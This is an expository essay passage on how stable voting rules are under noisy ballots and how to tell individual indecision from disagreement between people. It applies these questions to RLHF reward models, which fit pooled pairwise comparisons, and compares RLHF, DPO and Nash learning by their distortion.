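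These figures are for votes that are close before anyone makes a mistake. When a million people each choose between A and B with equal probability, the typical lead is about a thousand votes, or 0.1% of the total. But if 55% of 10,000 people favour A, a 5% error rate lowers A's expected share to 54.5%, and the chance that A loses is negligible. Very close results do happen, though. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2022) cites a list of 313 political elections in which the winner's lead was below 0.1%.

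### Three or more options

*Maximally Stable Gaussian Partitions with Discrete Applications* (2009) conjectures that plurality is the most stable rule when people vote for one of several options. Each vote is equally likely to go to any option, and noise replaces it with a fresh random vote with probability 1 − ρ. As in the theorem for two options, the conjecture covers only rules in which no voter has much influence.

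Mathematicians have proved the conjecture only in part. *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Small Correlations* (2020) proved the first case, for three candidates and very heavy noise. *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Correlations at most 1/10* (2023) extended the result to correlations between −1/43 and 1/10, and *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (2026) extended it to correlations between −1/2 and 2/5. The conjecture remains largely open for four or more candidates. Heilman gave a new proof for a related problem about dividing up space in *On the Propeller Conjecture* (October 2026), but noted that the closely related geometric conjecture behind plurality's stability is still open for four or more sets.

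Even for three candidates, the proof doesn't yet cover ordinary elections. If ρ is 2/5, noise redraws 60% of the votes, and a third of those match the original choice, so 40% of ballots change. An error rate of 5% corresponds to a ρ of 0.925, far outside the proven range. According to the 2020 paper, the conjecture fails if the candidates have unequal chances of winning, but the theorem for two options still holds.

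The conjecture also assumes that each voter names only one option. If people submit rankings, plurality looks much less stable. Boehmer and colleagues replaced each ballot with a random draw from a Mallows model centred on that ballot. They measured noise on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely random ballots), and defined a winner's robustness as the lowest noise level at which it won less than half the time.

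In simulated elections with 100 voters and ten candidates, Copeland and Borda winners were the most robust, followed by those of Bucklin, the single transferable vote and plurality, in that order. Bucklin counts voters' first choices, then their top two, and so on until a majority of voters have included the same candidate. When the original ballots were completely random, the average threshold was about 0.2 (4.5 swaps of neighbouring candidates per ballot) for plurality and the single transferable vote, and about 0.4 (9 swaps) for the other three rules. The earlier paper *On the Robustness of Winners* (2020) also found that Borda winners usually withstand random swaps better than plurality winners.

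Boehmer and colleagues explain plurality's fragility with an example. Fifty voters rank A first and B second, while 49 rank B first and A last, so A wins by one vote. If any one of the 50 swaps their top two candidates, B takes the lead, but A can gain a first place from the other 49 only by moving from last to first on a ballot. Plurality scores count only first places, so they don't show that B is directly behind A on 50 ballots.

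### Robustness in sport and politics

Boehmer and colleagues also tested real results, treating each Formula 1 championship from 1981 to 2018 as an election in which every race ranks the drivers. The average threshold was only 0.36, and eight of the 38 championships had thresholds below 0.1. In 2007, an average of five random swaps over the whole season gave the champion a 22% chance of losing. The 1994 champion won eight races and came second in two, but took no points from the other six. Most swaps involving him therefore reduced his points, and the runner-up soon became the more likely winner.

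Political results were more robust to noise. Boehmer and colleagues studied 1,317 Polish city councils elected in 2014, treating each constituency as a voter who ranks the parties and the party with the most seats as the winner. In the 1,193 cities without a tie, the average threshold was 0.78, and only seven cities had thresholds below 0.2. Ten of the twelve British general elections from 1974 to 2019 had thresholds of at least 0.9. In February 1974, however, Labour won 301 seats and the Conservatives 297. About 13 random swaps among the 635 constituencies would have given Labour a 12% chance of losing its lead.

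The size of a lead only partly predicted these differences in robustness. Its correlation with the robustness threshold was 0.66 in Formula 1 and 0.48 in the Polish councils. The 2014 championship winner finished 42 points ahead but lost 10% of the time at a noise level of 0.04.

The method treats every swap of neighbours as equally likely, so a driver who wins by a minute is as likely to drop to second as one who wins by a tenth of a second. Boehmer and colleagues suggest weighting swaps by the difference in finishing times. The political tests have the same weakness, because the model is as likely to reverse the top two parties in a safe seat as in a marginal one. A swap there represents thousands of people changing their votes, so we can learn little from the tests about how many mistaken ballots it would take to change a government.

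### A stable result can be a bad one

A stable result can produce less total utility than the alternative. In the million copies of the kindergarten, a 5% error rate would almost never overturn the majority for the extra toy, so the result would be very stable even though it leaves the sick children untreated.

A fragile result can also be appropriate. Boehmer and colleagues simulated elections in which about half the voters hold one ranking and the rest hold its exact reverse. The single transferable vote produced robust winners because the two camps' favourites meet in the final round, and a voter switches sides only by moving one all the way past the other. Under Copeland, a few small swaps in voters' rankings could make the winner lose to the neighbouring candidate. Boehmer and colleagues prefer the fragile result here because a small difference in the camps' sizes decides the winner,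 and a robust result would hide how evenly the voters were divided.

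## Telling one person's doubt apart from disagreement between people

Suppose many people each compare X with Y once, and 57% of their answers favour X. Everyone may lean slightly towards X, or the population may be split between people who are sure of X and people who are sure of Y. If answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1, these two populations produce the same data:

| | Mild leaning | Split |
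|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Everyone favours X by 0.29 | 60% favour X by 3, 40% favour Y by 10 |
| Answers favouring X | 57% | 57% |
| Average lead for X | 0.29 | −2.2 |

In the split population, the first group chooses X 95% of the time and the second group almost never does, so X gets 0.6 × 0.95 = 57% of the answers. But X's average lead in utility is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2, so Y has the higher total utility. Surveying more people once each won't distinguish the two cases, because X's share settles at 57% in both.

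The fractional count is designed to ignore this difference and selects X in both populations. Anyone who adds up utilities, or who can give different people different options, needs to know which population they have. In the split population, giving each person their preferred option is worth 1.8 units more per person than giving everyone Y. In the other population, everyone prefers X, so there is no gain from giving people different options.

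For a utilitarian, though, it makes no difference whether the conflict is between people or within them. Suppose everyone is torn, with a 60% chance on any given day of favouring X by 3 units and a 40% chance of favouring Y by 10. X again gets 57% of the answers, and Y is again better by 2.2 units per person on average. The two cases do differ in fairness. If the group always chooses X, the same 40% of the split population lose every time, while everyone in the torn population loses equally often.

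### What extra answers can reveal

The simplest way to tell a mild leaning from a split is to ask the same people again. People who lean slightly towards X will contradict themselves 49% of the time, and people in the split population only 5% of the time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) uses this to measure stable disagreement, which it defines as the chance that two different people give different answers minus the chance that one person gives two different answers. The result is zero if everyone has the same leaning, and 44 percentage points in the split population. Even a small sample can separate these cases. If we asked 50 people twice, we would expect about 24 reversals if everyone leaned slightly towards X, and about three in the split population.

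This works only if people think about the question afresh the second time. If they remember their first answer, they may repeat it to seem consistent, which makes a mild leaning look like certainty. If we wait a day before asking again, people who are torn will contradict themselves 49% of the time, just like people with a mild leaning, even though Y is better for those who are torn and X is better for those with a mild leaning. We could tell the two groups apart by asking twice on the same day and again on a later day, since a torn person's answers would mostly agree within a day but not between days.

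When people are forced to choose, X would also get 57% of the answers if 14% of people were sure of X and the other 86% had no preference and picked at random. Saravanan and colleagues prove that we can't work out from repeated answers how many people have no preference, but we can if people are allowed to abstain. With both kinds of data, we can work out the overall leaning, the amount of stable disagreement and the share of people without a preference.

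Measuring how much people prefer one option takes more answers. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same known β. If a person chooses X with probability *p* and Y with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, the utility gap multiplied by β is

ln(*p*/*q*) = (*p* − *q*) + (*p*² − *q*²)/2 + (*p*³ − *q*³)/3 + …

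Here *p*³ is the chance of choosing X three times in a row, so three answers per person are enough to estimate the first three terms. One answer per person gives only the first term, which is why 57% can indicate the wrong option.

The later terms shrink quickly, so the number of answers needed per person grows only with the logarithm of the precision we want. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this logarithmic growth. The number also depends heavily on β. By their formula, keeping the systematic error below 0.01 takes 12 answers per person if β is 1, but about 400 if β is 5. When people almost never contradict themselves, we can learn how strong their preference is only from very rare reversals. If the 40% in the split population favoured Y by 3 instead of 10, X would be the better option, and that 40% would choose X once in 21 answers instead of once in 22,000.

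Most people don't have to answer that many questions. One of Aiyer and Shao's methods draws the number of questions for each person at random and gives extra weight to the few long runs of answers. In simulations, it needed an average of 1 to 2.24 answers per person.

Answers about other options can help too. Suppose there are two types of people, each following its own Bradley-Terry model. With *n* options, we observe *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairwise shares and need to find 2*n* − 1 unknowns: *n* − 1 utility gaps for each type, and the proportion of people who are of the first type. Two options give one share for three unknowns, but five options give ten shares for nine unknowns. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) studies when pooled comparisons determine these unknowns, apart from exceptional cases. If we also know which answers came from the same person, we can group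 similar people and combine the answers within each group. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that this can recover most people's utilities from relatively few comparisons.

All these methods infer how strong a preference is from how consistently people answer. Answers can't separate β from utility, so repeated questions can show that the 40% are sure, but not that they have a lot at stake.

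### Language models trained on pooled comparisons

This problem arises when developers train language models to give answers that people like. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a single Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons. The fitted model, called the reward model, scores each response. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

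The reward model would learn a gap of ln(0.572/0.428), or about 0.29, between X and Y, whichever population the answers came from. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this fitting the preferences of a "mythical user". Real people resemble that user if everyone leans slightly towards X, but nobody does in the split population.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that if the data cover every pair of options equally often, the scores this procedure fits rank the options in the same order as the Borda voting rule. They call anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data "hidden context", such as who answered or what instructions they had.

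The proof rests on a property of the best-fitting scores. If *s*<sub>A</sub> is the score of option A and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), then at the best fit

Σ<sub>C</sub> σ(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>C</sub>) = Σ<sub>C</sub> Pr(A beats C),

where C runs over all the other options. That is, the model predicts the right total number of wins for every option. If it predicted too few for A, raising A's score would improve the fit. Now suppose A wins more often than B overall, but A's score is no higher. The model then predicts that A does no better than B against each of the other options, and wins at most half the time against B. It therefore predicts no more wins for A than for B, which contradicts the data. (The full proof also covers a small penalty on large scores, which ensures that a best fit exists.)

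The Borda order matches the order of average utilities if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option independently. Pooling is then harmless, because people differ only by noise. In other cases the two orders can conflict, even if the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility in every pair:

| Share of people | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
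| 51% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 49% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 5.1 | 1 | 0.245 |

If people always choose the option they value more, A wins 51% of comparisons against B and 51% against C, which gives it a Borda score of 1.02. B wins 49% against A and 100% against C, so its score is 1.49. The reward model would rank B first, although A is worth five times as much on average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons, however many comparisons are collected. In their example, a chatbot gives college admissions advice to customers who are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so training removes information that a minority badly needs.

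### Learning a distribution of scores

To address this, they had the reward model output a probability distribution over scores for each response. One version outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and another outputs probabilities for a fixed list of scores. Wide distributions are meant to flag responses where hidden context matters.

A 2023 experiment tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. In the version that uses a normal distribution, the observed responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from the helpfulness data alone, 77% for harmlessness alone, and 53% for both together. The lower figure for the combined data showed that relevant information was missing.

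They then presented reward models with pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers:

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Picked the more helpful response to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of listed scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
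| Both, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score was the 1st percentile of the distribution over listed scores, so it penalised responses that did badly on either objective. The improvement came from this caution, since averaging the same distribution did worse than an ordinary single score. The experiment tested reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

A wide distribution doesn't show whether people disagree with each other or are each unsure, because hidden context includes both. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds that comparisons can't determine the width when the distributions are normal, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged.

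They solve this by also asking whether each response clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1, and a response clears the low bar with probability 0.84 and the high bar with probability 0.5. The only normal distribution that fits both figures has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. This method improved results on four datasets where raters often disagreed. But the labels in these tests came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the scale came from those models too. If people supplied the labels, they would all need to put the bars in the same place, which is another interpersonal comparison.

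### What training methods can lose

Gölz and colleagues compare the distortion of RLHF with that of two other training methods, assuming that each person answers according to their own Bradley-Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1:

- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model and is equivalent to RLHF in their analysis.
- Nash learning, which looks for a model that no permitted alternative would beat in more than half of comparisons.

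| Method | Distortion with no limit on leaving the starting model | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | About β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | About β/2 when β is large | About β/2 when β is large |

Without a limit, RLHF follows the Borda rule and Nash learning produces a maximal lottery. Gölz and colleagues had shown only that RLHF's distortion was between about β and a multiple of β², and Alipour and Goyal's bound for the Borda rule settled where in that range it falls. If each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2.

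To see why, suppose β is 5 and there are 100 options. About 20% of people value one special option at 1 and the rest at 0, while the other 80% value it at 0 and the others at 0.1. The answers then split evenly for every pair of options. The special option is worth about 2.5 times as much as any other on average, but it can't be identified from these answers. Collecting several answers from each person could reveal it, because the minority would consistently favour the same option.

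In practice, developers do limit how far the trained model can move, and this can make RLHF much worse. Consider three responses, again with β = 5:

| Share of people | Value of P | Value of Q | Value of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

R is the best response, but suppose the starting model almost never produces it and the limit prevents training from changing this much. Training then amounts to choosing between P and Q. If nearly all the comparisons are against R, the scores of P and Q depend on how often each beats R. Q beats R 3.6% of the time, because a few people like Q a lot, while P beats R only 3.2% of the time. RLHF therefore favours Q, although P is worth over six times as much on average and would win 71% of direct comparisons with Q. In a similar example with β at 10, the ratio of average values is more than 600.

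Nash learning avoids this because it compares the trained model with every model the limit allows, including the one with the highest average utility. The trained model wins at least half of its comparisons against that one, which guarantees the β/2 bound. If people choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and Nash learning's distortion is at most 2.34.

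The bad cases for RLHF require a large mismatch between the responses people compare and the ones the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the starting model itself. They also study one prompt at a time, so they don't cover errors from generalising across prompts.

Choosing a method therefore partly means choosing a voting rule, even if developers don't think of it that way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews systems that learn such rules from data instead of deriving them from axioms. Developers can include a condition in the training objective, such as that nobody gains by lying, but the trained system may still violate it. In learned auctions, for example, training penalises the amount a bidder could gain by lying. If the search for profitable lies misses the most profitable one,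 the auction appears less vulnerable to lying than it is.

### Separating noise from disagreement in real data

Real raters sometimes contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI responses after three days and favoured the same side 68% of the time. With so few people, this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that it isn't safe to assume raters are either perfectly consistent or purely random.

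Some researchers try to remove the noise before combining answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats logical contradictions as errors and filters them out, but keeps differences in how good or bad raters think a response is. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some answers don't express a preference, because people will answer a question even if they have no view. When they removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on what was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

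A shift that large means the inconsistent raters' answers didn't cancel out. They may have been biased in one direction, or they may have had different values from everyone else. Filtering is an improvement in the first case, but in the second it excludes people from the decision. It would also exclude anyone who is truly torn. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference. They suggest giving such answers less weight and dropping only those that seem to reflect no view.

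Consistency checks can also miss errors. Two people may each answer consistently even if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean supportive. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work systematically distort their answers. If raters prefer shorter responses when they are tired, questions repeated at the end of every shift will get consistent answers that reflect their tiredness.

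### The case for pooling

Pooled comparisons are much easier to collect. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the responses of two language models, had received 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, according to Aiyer and Shao. That is fewer than three votes per user, usually about different prompts, so estimating each person's values separately is unlikely to work.

Linking answers to individuals also creates a privacy risk. A long record of someone's moral and political choices is sensitive, and it may identify them even without a name. An organiser who only wants to measure stable disagreement can ask a small random sample the same questions twice, keep the pairs of answers and discard the identities. Everyone else can answer once, anonymously. Estimating each person's preferences, or tailoring responses to each person, requires more intrusive records.

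Some people would pool everyone's answers even if individual data were easy to get, because they think only the share of answers on each side should count. They see each answer as a vote, and don't think a minority should get its way just because its members are more certain. One reason for this view is that certainty is hard to separate from stakes. Another is that if certainty counted, people would have an incentive to feign it, which anyone can do by giving the same answer every time.

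In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) distinguish combining different people's judgments from dealing with uncertainty, and argue that choosing how to combine people's judgments is itself a moral decision. A developer who pools the judgments, discards who made each one, and fits one set of scores has decided that a divided population should count the same as one in which everyone is slightly unsure. That may be defensible for a question such as which of two summaries reads better, but it is harder to defend when a minority could lose as much as the low-income students who never hear about the grants.
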